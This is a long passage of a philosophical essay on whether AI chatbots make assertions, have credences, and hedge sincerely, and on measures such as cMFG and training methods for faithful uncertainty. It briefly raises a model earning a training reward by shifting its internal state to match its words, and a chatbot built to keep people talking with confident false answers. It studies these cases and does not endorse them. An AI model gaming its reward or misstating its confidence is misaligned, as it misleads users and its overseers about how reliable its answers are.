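- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do so.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right, and some models may be sensitive to this because human ratings shape their behaviour during training. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that losing credibility isn't bad for a chatbot. They compare it to a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself, but pressing the button doesn't punish it, and its readings aren't assertions.

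The argument therefore depends on whether chatbots have interests. Butlin and Viebahn don't fully explain what interests are, but suggest that a system would probably need to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings to have them. If users stop trusting a chatbot, its developer loses money, but the chatbot itself is harmed only if it has interests. A critic could object that a speaker can assert something without being vulnerable to sanctions, as when a dying man who no longer cares about his reputation tells his family where the will is. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that he belongs to a community whose members can normally sanction one another, whereas no existing chatbot has ever been open to sanction.

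### An argument from respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same conclusion from the attitude speakers have towards their listeners. Almotahari uses "assertion" for speech that passes on knowledge in the direct way people do when they give someone their word. The argument relies on discursive respect, a disposition to take the other person's goal in the conversation properly into account and act accordingly:

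1. Cooperative speakers must have discursive respect.
2. Present language models can't have it.
3. So they can't speak cooperatively.
4. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge the way the most successful human assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present language models can't assert.

Almotahari defends step 2 by arguing that respect in a joint activity demands respect in return. If you take my goals into account and I ignore yours, I am taking advantage of you. So if the treaty model had discursive respect for its user, the user would owe it the same. Almotahari holds that we owe language models no such respect and concludes that they have no discursive respect for us.

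Opponents may say this dispute is only about words. Freiman and Miller ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since passengers learn the same thing from the same loudspeaker. We could call the computer's version a "quasi-assertion" that works the same way. Almotahari replies that if quasi-assertions depend on cooperation, models can't make them either, and if they don't, they pass on knowledge in a fundamentally different way than assertions do. Models might be more like reliable clocks, from which we learn the time without anyone telling us.

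Step 2 is the most vulnerable. Someone impressed by how well chatbots adapt to users' goals could accept the link between respect and reciprocity and conclude that we do owe chatbots some respect. To resist this, Almotahari needs a reason to think we owe them none, and that reason can't assume that chatbots are unable to cooperate.

### Make-believe, proto-assertion and human-centred theories

If chatbots don't assert, we need to explain why talking to them feels like conversation and how we learn from it. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) proposes that their outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe. Such a game can teach us about the real world. A teacher who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites pupils to imagine Italy as a boot, and they learn where a real town is. Similarly, a user can imagine that a speaker has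 said "1887" and learn the date, provided the system is reliable.

Mallory applies this to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He thought its users were becoming deluded. Mallory thinks the secretary may just have been imagining a conversation, without believing that the program was a person.

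Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's make-believe account treats chatbots too much like calculators. Mallory sees a chatbot as just a better prop for the game of make-believe, but Williams and Bayne think it is closer than a calculator to a real speaker, in substance as well as appearance. They also reject proxy accounts, which, according to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, assign responsibility for a chatbot's speech to its owners.

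Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are proto-asserters, which have only some of the features of asserters, or have them only to a limited degree. A toddler who answers a question about her day with "zoo!" may not fully understand the word, track her listener's beliefs or care about her credibility. But she is on the way to asserting, as a child taking unsteady steps is on the way to walking. Chatbots have a different mix of strengths and weaknesses, and Williams and Bayne suspect that toddlers are closer to full assertion. Green and Michel reject such halfway cases because they think asserting, like promising or betting, doesn't come in degrees.

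The self-calibrating thermometer is a problem for this view too. It meets two of the three conditions for sanction, so Williams and Bayne may have to count it as a proto-asserter. They could reply that it neither shifts between stating and pretending nor gives reasons for its readings, but then they need to say how many such features a proto-asserter must have.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) predict that existing accounts of assertion will prove "parochial" because they are too centred on humans, and that a more abstract account would fit AI systems. To choose one, they suggest asking which account would give listeners the most knowledge, and say that this makes the knowledge norm tempting. They leave the account for others to develop, partly because Cappelen doubts that assertion is a useful category. Williams and Bayne reply that someone would have to produce this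 account and show that it is better than its rivals, not just that it includes chatbots.

### Whether language models have credences

Researchers regularly say that a model is 70% confident of something. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about such statements:

- Researchers generally mean them literally.
- It is plausible that language models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
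- Even if models have credences, current methods may not measure them.

For the first claim, Keeling and Street think "confidence" is more than a label for useful, calibrated numbers. The researchers say they want honest models, and some warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if the model has some confidence of its own to report.

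The second claim concerns credences as real mental states that help cause behaviour. Keeling and Street give little weight to models' own reports, since training teaches models to mimic how people talk. Better evidence comes from probes, small networks that predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Probes do better than chance, so the activity contains information about truth. But what the probes detect might not be a belief. They would give the same result if they detected a desire that happened to be stronger for true statements. And even a belief-like state might not come in degrees.

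The third claim applies to each of the usual measures. A model generates its stated confidence by a random process, so it could have given a different report. The probabilities a model assigns to possible next words are hard to interpret as credences because a credence is about a claim, not a word. If a model assigns 70% to "Yes" and 12% to "probably", there is no obvious way to combine them into a single credence.

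Sampling agreement depends on settings that the user chooses. One is the temperature *T*, which controls how varied the outputs are. The model gives each possible next word a score *x*, and the probability of choosing that word is proportional to e<sup>*x*/*T*</sup>. Suppose the treaty model chooses in one step between 1887 and 1889, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of 1887 becomes

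0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84,

and at a temperature of 2 it falls to about 0.60. Nothing inside the model has changed, so these can't all be its credence. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1, normally the value used in training, may be the least arbitrary choice. But they still see no established reason why agreement at that setting should reveal a credence.

### Evidence from 2026

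More recent work tests whether models act as if they had beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of up to 1,500 cases, drawn from kidney-disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf and the forecasting of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, while others asked the model to make a decision or accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder used some of the answers to infer a single number for each case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers.

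For the most capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weak models did much worse, and often had a higher threshold for the same choice when it was presented as a bet. In the best models, one stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. A single report from these models was therefore informative, even though Keeling and Street are right that it is partly a matter of chance.

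Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all these results and still deny that the models have beliefs. The results count most for interpretationists, who hold that a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs. Someone who thinks a belief needs a particular kind of internal cause will want more evidence. It is also unclear whether a belief would belong to the model or to a single run of it. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which reasoning they happened to write, so a belief may belong partly to a single run.

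There is also evidence that models' apparent beliefs don't respond to new evidence as beliefs should. Suppose one person has seen one head in two coin tosses and another has seen 20 in 40. If both started with no view about the coin's bias, both should give heads a probability of 0.5. After one more head, the first should move to 0.6 but the second only to about 0.51, because the second estimate is based on more evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, use "weight" to mean a belief's resistance to change.

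In one experiment, nine models received the same evidence about a coin, either as a list of tosses or as a summary of the totals, and then saw new tosses. A rational observer would treat 64 tosses as worth 64 in either form. The models treated them as worth 20 to 53 tosses when they saw the list and 9 to 151 when they saw the summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the totals in their reasoning, the figures improved to between 58 and 67.

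Li and colleagues conclude that the models retain an answer but not the evidence for it, and have to work out how strong that evidence was from whatever text they can reread. This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's findings, because a state can guide many decisions at one moment and still respond badly to new evidence later. If the treaty model is similar, 0.70 might predict which bets on 1887 it would accept, but not how much a catalogue entry for 1889 would change its confidence. That is less than we normally expect of a credence, though people also fall short of what probability theory requires.

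### What each norm demands

Some norms of assertion don't depend on the speaker's mental states. Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, considers a chatbot that tells a citizen whether a cabinet secretary was seriously corrupt. Jülich draws on the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that asserting a mathematical claim requires having a construction that proves it. Jülich proposes that a machine's unqualified answers on high-stakes matters should come with a certificate of their grounds that auditors can check and the public can challenge.

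The table compares this rule with the main norms of assertion and two norms for probability statements. The last column marks the rules that any true output satisfies.

| Norm | Belief | Credence | Grounds | Openness to blame | Only true output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth norm | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Knowledge norm | Yes, on the usual view | No | Yes | No | No |
| Belief norm | Yes | No | No | No | No |
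| Reasonable-belief norm (Lackey) | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Positional norm | For "1887" and "I think" | Possibly, for "probably" | For "1887" | No | No |
| Expressivist norm for "90% likely" | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Moss's norm for "90% likely" | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Commitment account | No | No | Yes, if challenged | Yes | No |
| Truthfulness standard (Evans and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | Roughly |
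| Certificate rule | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Suppose language models can assert but have no beliefs. Every unhedged answer they give then violates the belief norm, even a true answer copied from a reliable catalogue, so a developer can't use the norm to tell good answers from bad. The knowledge norm has the same problem unless Tebben is right that knowledge requires commitment rather than belief. Lackey's norm still works if we reword it for speakers without beliefs. The truth norm, the truthfulness standard and the certificate rule are unaffected.

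A model without credences would likewise break the expressivist norm and Moss's norm whenever it gave a percentage. It could still say that the evidence gives 1887 a 55% probability, because that describes the evidence. If nobody can blame the model, then on the commitment account a person or company must take on the model's duties.

If models can't assert at all, norms that apply only to assertions, including the truth norm, don't cover the model's "1887". The truthfulness standard and the certificate rule still apply, because they are proposed rules for what AI systems may output.

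### Whether the norms carry over

The most direct argument for applying the norms of assertion to chatbots anyway is that people rely on their answers:

1. Users rely on a chatbot's flat answers much as they rely on a person's assertions.
2. Norms of assertion protect people who rely on what others tell them.
3. So these norms apply to a chatbot's flat answers.

If the norms of assertion are constitutive, a system that can't assert doesn't break them, however many people it misleads. Similarly, a cat that pushes a bishop straight down a chessboard hasn't made an illegal move, because it isn't playing chess, even if a spectator thinks it is. If chatbots are proto-asserters, the norms might partly apply to them, as they do to toddlers, whom adults correct but seldom blame.

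The argument is much stronger if the norms are social expectations. A community can decide what it will accept from a machine and hold the machine's developer to it, as it does with food labels, which don't assert anything by themselves either. The argument then gives people a reason to adopt a norm for chatbots, but it doesn't prove that one already applies or settle which one to adopt.

Norms for AI systems could also come from their functions. According to Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, Simion and Kelp argue that artefacts have functions that come from their design or history, and that each function comes with norms. A clock that runs ten minutes slow fails by the standard for clocks, even though it asserts nothing. If the treaty model's function is to inform users, it malfunctions when it states 90% confidence on questions it gets right 55% of the time.

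This argument depends on which function the system is taken to have. A company could design a chatbot to keep people talking, and confident false answers might serve that purpose well. Simion and Kelp could instead appeal to the chatbot's history, since people may keep using it because it informs them. But if people keep using it for companionship, that history won't support a norm of accuracy, and users who want accurate answers will need a norm that doesn't depend on the system's function.

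Honesty is harder to transfer to AI systems. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that it presupposes trust, which is more than reliance. Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his walks. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. We rely on alarm clocks and climbing ropes in the same way, whereas trusting someone involves treating them as a person. So calling a system honest or dishonest makes sense only if it is appropriate to treat it as a person.

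Nejati-Mehr and colleagues use this to criticise Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI", which is meant to be safe because it has no agency and because it is honest. They think personhood requires agency, so the system could be neither honest nor dishonest, and Bengio should call it reliable instead. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is at least consistent on this point, because it treats Claude as something people might appropriately trust. Simion and Kelp would allow a mere tool to be trustworthy, since they define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations and think artefacts can have obligations. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have obligations of the relevant kind, but accept that their notion of honesty would apply to a Scientist AI if Simion and Kelp were right. If Simion and Kelp are wrong and the treaty model is only a tool, its "I am 90%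 sure" is unreliable but not dishonest, and a user who acted on it could be frustrated with the model but would have no reason to feel betrayed.

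## When a confidence word is sincere

Suppose language models have credences. A model that says "I am 70% sure" then expresses a credence of 0.70, and is sincere if it has that credence. But "probably" and "almost certainly" don't specify a number, so we need a rule for how much confidence each expresses.

### Belief as confidence above a threshold

The Lockean thesis, which Richard Foley named after John Locke, is a rule of this kind for belief. It says that a person should believe a proposition if and only if their credence in it is above a certain threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* also describes the proposal that people should believe whatever they consider more likely to be true than false, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5 if their credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. Some defenders of the thesis add that belief is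 nothing more than sufficient credence, just as being a millionaire is nothing more than having enough money. Others regard belief as a separate state that ought to correspond to credence.

We can extend the thesis to confidence words by giving each word *w* a minimum credence *t<sub>w</sub>*:

A speaker who applies *w* to *p* is sincere only if their credence in *p* is at least *t<sub>w</sub>*.

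"Probably" might need a credence a little over 0.5, and "almost certainly" a credence of 0.95. The threshold for a flat answer, one with no confidence word, is harder to set. DeRose finds it acceptable to say of a lottery ticket "It's all but certain that it's a loser" but not "It's a loser", which suggests that the flat answer needs the higher credence. But Liam's flat statement that John will bring Indian food seems acceptable with a credence of 0.55, and he could hardly have said "almost certainly". If both judgments are right, a flat answer sometimes needs a higher credence than "almost certainly" and sometimes a lower one.

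If a confidence word requires only a minimum credence, someone with a credence of 0.99 can also sincerely say "probably". But if sincerity means that the word matches the speaker's credence, each word needs an upper limit too.

### Lotteries and long answers

Williamson used lotteries to argue that assertion requires knowledge, but they also raise a problem for the view that people should believe any claim in which their credence exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.95, and exactly one of 1,000 tickets will win. For each ticket, a person's credence that it will lose is 0.999, so they should believe that it will lose. Yet these 1,000 beliefs can't all be true. Raising the threshold doesn't help unless it reaches 1, because for any lower threshold *t*, the same problem arises in a lottery with more than 1/(1 − *t*) tickets. For a threshold of 0.95, that means any lottery with more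 than 20 tickets.

Long AI answers have a milder form of the problem. If a chatbot makes 20 independent flat claims, each with a credence of 0.95, the probability that all of them are true is

0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36.

If the 20 claims were independent, the credence in each would have to be about 0.997 for the whole answer to have a 95% chance of containing no errors. Real claims are seldom independent. A chatbot that has confused two treaties, for example, will probably get several details wrong. If each claim had a 0.95 chance of being true, the chance that all 20 were true would be 0.95 if the errors always occurred together, and zero if no two ever did, because 20 separate chances of 0.05 add up to 1. The second case is like saying of each ticket in a 20-ticket lottery that it will lose, when one of them must win.

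Hedged claims also raise a problem when combined. A speaker with a credence of 0.70 in each of two independent claims should have a credence of only 0.49 that both are true, so they could sincerely say "probably" of each claim but not of both together. Few people find this puzzling. The problem is more puzzling for flat claims because listeners combine them freely, as Benton's two detectives do.

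Defenders of the Lockean thesis conclude that it can be rational to believe each of many claims without believing them all together. They can support this with the kind of scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. If a true belief earns 1 point and a false one loses 19, the threshold for belief is 0.95. Someone who believes of each of the 1,000 tickets that it will lose scores 980 points, because 999 of those beliefs are true and one is false. Adding the belief that *all* of them will lose would lower the score by 19, so the seemingly inconsistent policy of leaving it out scores better.

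Critics reply that the purpose of believing things is to reason from them, and that people who believe two claims should be able to conclude that both are true. Some conclude that belief requires certainty, although people are certain of very little. Others conclude that belief is a different attitude from credence, so someone can be 99.9% sure that a lottery ticket will lose without believing that it will.

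Another response is to let the threshold vary. It might rise with the stakes, so that a credence of 0.70 is enough for "1887" in a quiz but not in a legal document. Oddly, the same answer from the same state could then be sincere to one user and insincere to another, and a chatbot often can't tell what a user has at stake. The threshold might also depend on the question. When someone asks whether ticket 7 will lose, "yes" seems a reasonable thing to believe. When they ask which ticket will win, every ticket is equally likely, and the threshold might be high enough to rule out any belief about a particular ticket. This keeps the conflicting beliefs from arising under the same question, but it helps less with a long answer, which addresses many questions at once and offers all the claims to the same reader.

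### Whose threshold counts

Suppose the treaty model used "almost certainly" for every credence above 0.6. By its own threshold, it would be sincere in saying "almost certainly 1887" at 0.70. But the user couldn't know about that threshold and would take the phrase in its ordinary sense. If what a speaker expresses depends on what the words mean to the people who use them, then the public threshold determines whether the model is sincere. A speaker who misunderstands the word may still not intend to deceive.

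Some institutions publish thresholds for confidence words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for probabilities of at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90% and "virtually certain" for at least 99%. Ordinary English has no agreed thresholds, and people interpret the words differently. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people in the United States sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the speaker thought it was. Participants answered in steps of five percentage points, for 14 expressions from "almost certain" to "highly unlikely". Stronger expressions typically received higher figures, but two randomly chosen participants gave the same figure only 17.6% of the time. Always choosing the most common figure for each expression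 would have matched a participant's answer 27.6% of the time.

Seven of the ten language models that Belem and colleagues tested agreed with the human answers more often than individual people did, and the best, Gemini, reached 25.4% agreement. The models did worse when their training already favored a view on the topic. In sentences about easy trivia, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, the six best models rated the speaker's confidence an average of 7 points lower when the claim was false than when it was true, even though the hedges were the same. The difference was much smaller for people. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may have changed in newer ones.

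Because readers interpret hedges differently, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents a hedged statement by a spread of probabilities instead of a single figure. The average shows how strong the statement sounds, and a narrow spread shows that readers agree about it. If this is right, a hedge can be sincere by one reader's threshold and insincere by another's, so a careful speaker would choose words that are sincere by most readers' thresholds.

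Most language models have trouble choosing suitable words even when given the numbers. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, showed nine models sets of 100 predicted probabilities for events such as floods, cancer and sightings of the northern lights. The models had to describe each event's likelihood with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They also had to describe how uncertain the prediction was, as shown by the spread of the 100 probabilities. A score from 0 to 1 measured whether stronger words went with higher numbers, with a penalty for never using some of the words.

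GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and the next best model scored 0.78. For uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, and no model exceeded 0.40. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the uncertainty words against the variance of the predictions instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. They also compared the likelihood words with ranges that experts had set. GPT-5.4 was off by 0.08 on average, while most of the others were off by 0.24 to 0.41. All nine models tended to overstate how likely events were, though GPT-5.4 did so by only 0.01.

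The experiment tested how well models match words to probabilities, not whether they use those words sincerely, because the prompt supplied the probabilities. It suggests that most of these models would often hedge badly even with exact information about their own confidence. GPT-5.4 is an exception for likelihood words. It chooses them well when the prompt gives the probabilities, so if it uses "almost certainly" at a credence of 0.70, the fault probably lies in the connection between its words and its own state.

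### How cMFG measures the match

The usual measure of that connection is conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. Yona and colleagues explain how to calculate it:

1. For each claim in a response, measure the model's confidence by sampling agreement.
2. Estimate the claim's decisiveness, the probability that a reader would give it based only on the wording. In practice another language model makes this estimate.
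3. Take the gap between decisiveness and confidence for each claim, average the gaps, and subtract the result from 1. This is the response's faithfulness.
4. Sort responses into equally wide bands of confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and then average the bands. Without this step, a model that was confident about nearly everything could score well by always sounding confident.

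The treaty model's confidence in 1887 is 0.70. With some plausible figures for decisiveness, its possible replies score as follows:

| Reply | Decisiveness | Gap from 0.70 | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1887." | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| "Almost certainly 1887." | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| "I am 90% sure it was 1887." | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| "Probably 1887." | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "Possibly 1887." | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

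The measure penalizes understating confidence as much as overstating it, so a confidence word counts as sincere only when it matches the speaker's actual confidence.

If a model never hedged, its faithfulness would equal its confidence, which averages 0.5 across the bands. Yona and colleagues interpret a cMFG of 0.5 as meaning that a model's decisiveness is unrelated to its confidence. In May 2026 they reported that leading models typically scored between 0.5 and 0.7, which they regard as only a weak match between the two.

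Even that may be generous. By the same formula, a model that called every answer a fifty-fifty guess would have an average gap of 0.25 and score 0.75, although its words would be just as unrelated to its confidence. So a model could move from 0.5 to 0.7 by hedging every answer, and only a score above 0.75 rules out that it used the same hedge every time.

### Whether models use hedges consistently on their own terms

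Decisiveness depends on how readers interpret a phrase. A model's thresholds for using a phrase might differ from ours, but users could learn them if the model applied them consistently. Liu and Cohan tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge a model used, they averaged the sampling agreement of the sentences containing it. They then checked how well this average predicted the sampling agreement of new sentences containing the same hedge.

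The predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. The same word tended to go with higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate. A user who had learned how confident a model was when it said "probably" on easy history questions would therefore overestimate the model's confidence when it used the word on hard ones.

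The hedges also differed little in average confidence. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these averages was only 8% to 29% of their mean, although the models' confidence in individual answers generally ranged from 0 to 1. For some models, the order of the hedges was stable across datasets largely because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the markers. With it included, the rankings on different datasets had an average correlation of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models, where 1 means the same order every time. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B.

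For most of these models, then, we can infer something about their confidence from whether they hedge, but little from which hedge they choose. This undermines the defence that a model's "almost certainly" is sincere by a private standard, because the models don't apply such a standard consistently enough.

### Training models to hedge faithfully

Training can improve the match considerably. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) had models write several answers to each question and attach a confidence score to every sentence. They rewarded scores that were close to the model's sampling agreement, and also rewarded correct answers, calibration and proper formatting. The model then predicted how faithful its own scores were. For answers with above-average faithfulness, the researchers multiplied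 that part of the training signal by 1 + *Z*, where

*Z* = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)².

An accurate prediction counted up to twice as much as a completely wrong one. In a separate step, another language model rewrote the answers, replacing the scores with suitable hedges.

Training used 2,000 questions from a single dataset, and testing used ten datasets. The results were scored with a revised cMFG, because the original is sensitive to how a model's confidence is distributed.

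| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Special prompting | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, numbers | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With self-prediction, numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| With self-prediction, rewritten in words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Much larger models did worse even with the special prompting, with GPT-5 scoring 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. The trained models' accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen. Liu and colleagues also found that the match held at all levels of confidence, whereas the original models did badly when their confidence was low. This is better evidence than the average score, since a model that always used the same hedge couldn't match its confidence at every level.

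The hedges in the last row come from an editor that matches phrases to scores. They can still be sincere if sincerity is only a match between words and state, and if we count the model and the editor as one speaker. A model could also earn the reward by changing its state to match its words, for example by repeating an answer more consistently after calling it certain.

The method of Yeh and colleagues also rewrites answers with new hedges, but it matches them to how often answers are right. It estimates how confident an answer sounds, adjusts that estimate using a record of right and wrong answers, and finds hedges that readers interpret as the adjusted level of confidence. Yeh and colleagues call the result more "faithful", meaning that readers will be less surprised when they learn whether the answer was right. For the treaty model, their method would look for a hedge that readers interpret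 as about 55% confidence, while Liu and colleagues' training would aim for 70%.

### What the scores assume

Every cMFG score treats sampling agreement as the model's credence, so Keeling and Street's doubts about that assumption also apply to the scores. In the earlier example with two candidate years, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowered the agreement on 1887 from 0.70 to about 0.60. "Probably 1887" would score 0.90 instead of 1.00, even though the model and its words were the same. Other measures of confidence can give entirely different values from sampling agreement.

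The estimates of decisiveness may also be biased, because a language model makes them. If that model interprets hedges as the models of 2024 did, it will rate "probably" as more decisive when it rates the claim as true. A low score also doesn't show that a model is trying to deceive anyone, because a model whose training favoured confident wording would get the same score as one that deliberately exaggerated.

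The scores separate sincerity from truth. A model that gave the same wrong year in all 100 runs, without hedging, would get full marks for faithfulness, as a sincere but mistaken person should.

### "Almost certainly 1887" and "probably 1887"

If the model's credence is 0.70, "almost certainly 1887" is insincere by any ordinary threshold. Even a threshold as low as 0.90 is 20 points higher. The phrase could meet that threshold only if the model's real credence is the 90% it states rather than its sampling agreement, and it would still fall short of 0.95.

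If a model is 70% confident that the year was 1887, its answer "Probably 1887" is sincere if "probably" requires more than 50% confidence. It is also sincere if the word requires the 66% that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change sets for "likely". A reader who reserves "probably" for chances of 75% or more would disagree, but the model's confidence would be only five points too low.

That verdict covers the 70 runs in which the model answers 1887. Suppose in 10 of the other runs it says "Probably 1889". Its credence in 1889 is then 0.10, so the same hedge is insincere, with a faithfulness of 0.40. A user who asks only once can't tell which kind of run produced the answer. The hedge has to depend on the model's confidence in the particular year it names, so adding "probably" to every answer about treaties would not solve this.

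## Reports from a speaker with no single degree of confidence

Most of the tests of sincerity so far compare a speaker's words with a single credence. The treaty model offers two candidates for that number, since it answers "1887" in 70% of its runs and says that it is 90% sure. People also have trouble settling on a number. Lyon (2017), in *Vague Credence*, imagines someone who puts their credence in rain tomorrow at 80%. If a friend asks "Why not 81%?", they will probably have no answer. There are three possible explanations:

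- Their credence is imprecise. They have a definite attitude, but a set or interval of probabilities, such as 0.7 to 0.9, describes it better than any single number.
- Their credence is indeterminate. There is no fact about which number is right, just as there is no fact about exactly where a cloud ends.
- Their credence is unknown to them. They have a precise credence but can't tell what it is, just as a marble has an exact mass that a kitchen scale shows only roughly.

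A person can have an imprecise credence and also not know its limits. Terminology varies. The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose distinction Lyon uses, calls a credence "imprecise" when the person can't state it exactly and "indeterminate" when it isn't a single number.

### A fair coin and a mystery coin

The main argument for imprecise credences is that some evidence is too unspecific to support a single number. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, illustrates this with two coins. You know that the first is fair, but all you know about the second is that its chance of landing heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. Everyone agrees that your credence in heads should be 0.5 for the fair coin. One argument for also having a credence of 0.5 for the second coin is that you have no reason to favour any of its possible chances, and they average 0.5.

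The philosopher James Joyce, who defends imprecise credences, objects that if you have a credence of 0.5 that the mystery coin will land heads, you treat the evidence as if it ruled out the other chances. He thinks your credence should include every value from 0.05 to 0.95.

Defenders of precise credences can reply that a credence of 0.5 doesn't rule anything out, and that the coins differ in how your credence should change when you learn more. If you consider all the possible chances equally likely, seeing the mystery coin land heads once should raise your credence in heads on the next toss to 0.635, while for the fair coin it should stay at 0.5. Joyce can respond that your evidence doesn't support treating the chances as equally likely either. The dispute depends on whether unspecific evidence calls for an equally unspecific credence. Lyon finds this principle plausible but knows of no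 argument for or against it.

### One model, several numbers

Measures of a model's confidence in a single answer can vary widely with the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five small open models had given to questions from four datasets. They kept each answer fixed and measured the probability that the model assigned to the answer's words after different prompts. This score averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability. Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt provides a neutral baseline.

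Stated confidence also depended on irrelevant details. On trivia questions, the models rated the standard form of a correct answer 11 points higher on average than another accepted form. Across all the datasets, they rated the standard correct answer only 6 points higher than another model's plausible wrong answer.

Sampling agreement can be high even when a model is often wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small test in which Claude Opus 4.7 answered 48 difficult science questions ten times each. Its agreement averaged 0.94, but its most common answer was right only 58% of the time. Agreement can also be low when a model has no doubts. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) finds that agreement falls when a question has several correct answers, because the model gives different ones in different runs. If a user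 asked the treaty model to name one of the two states, it might name each in half its runs while being certain that both had signed.

Some of the variation is noise. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) reports that models' stated probabilities had an average standard deviation of about 10 points across repeats of the same prompt. Telling the models how their answers would be scored changed the figures by about 12 points, but most of the difference between 10 and 12 came from a Llama model, whose figures moved by 22 points. For the other models, changing the prompt made no more difference than repeating the original.

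Small changes in reported confidence matter when a system acts on the number. In the trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues, rewording the request for confidence moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 80%. An application that showed users only answers above that threshold would have shown those answers under one wording and hidden them under another.

Other results suggest more stability. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence in two ways on 100 questions, and the two sets of figures correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. But a correlation can be high even if one wording produces higher figures throughout. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asking for a percentage instead of a decimal changed the models' overconfidence by less than 10 points in four cases out of five.

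### Which condition a model is in

The treaty model might have a credence that it can't report accurately. Its credence could be the 0.70 probability it gives to 1887, which a single run can't detect, and the run generates "90%" instead. This assumes that the prompt behind the 0.70 reveals the model's credence better than other prompts do. It is hard to see why any one prompt would, if changing the prompt can move the probability of an answer from 0.149 to 0.732.

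One response is that the model has a different precise credence in each context. Otherwise, its credence across contexts is probably indeterminate. Titelbaum notes that it can be similarly hard to assign a credence to people whose betting behaviour changes over time. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) finds that models' probabilities for the next day's return on an asset are often incoherent, to a degree that depends on the prompt. A model that accurately reported a single probability function each time could not give such answers.

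There is less evidence that models have imprecise credences of the kind Joyce recommends. Two conflicting measurements don't amount to an attitude that covers everything between them. A rational imprecise credence should also reflect how specific the evidence is, and Li and colleagues found that models keep poor track of how much evidence they have seen. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) presents prompts that ask models for imprecise probabilities, because ordinary methods fail on some kinds of questions, including ambiguous ones. The ranges models give in response are useful to study, but they are generated text, like the 90%, and need the same checking.

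### Four ways to report

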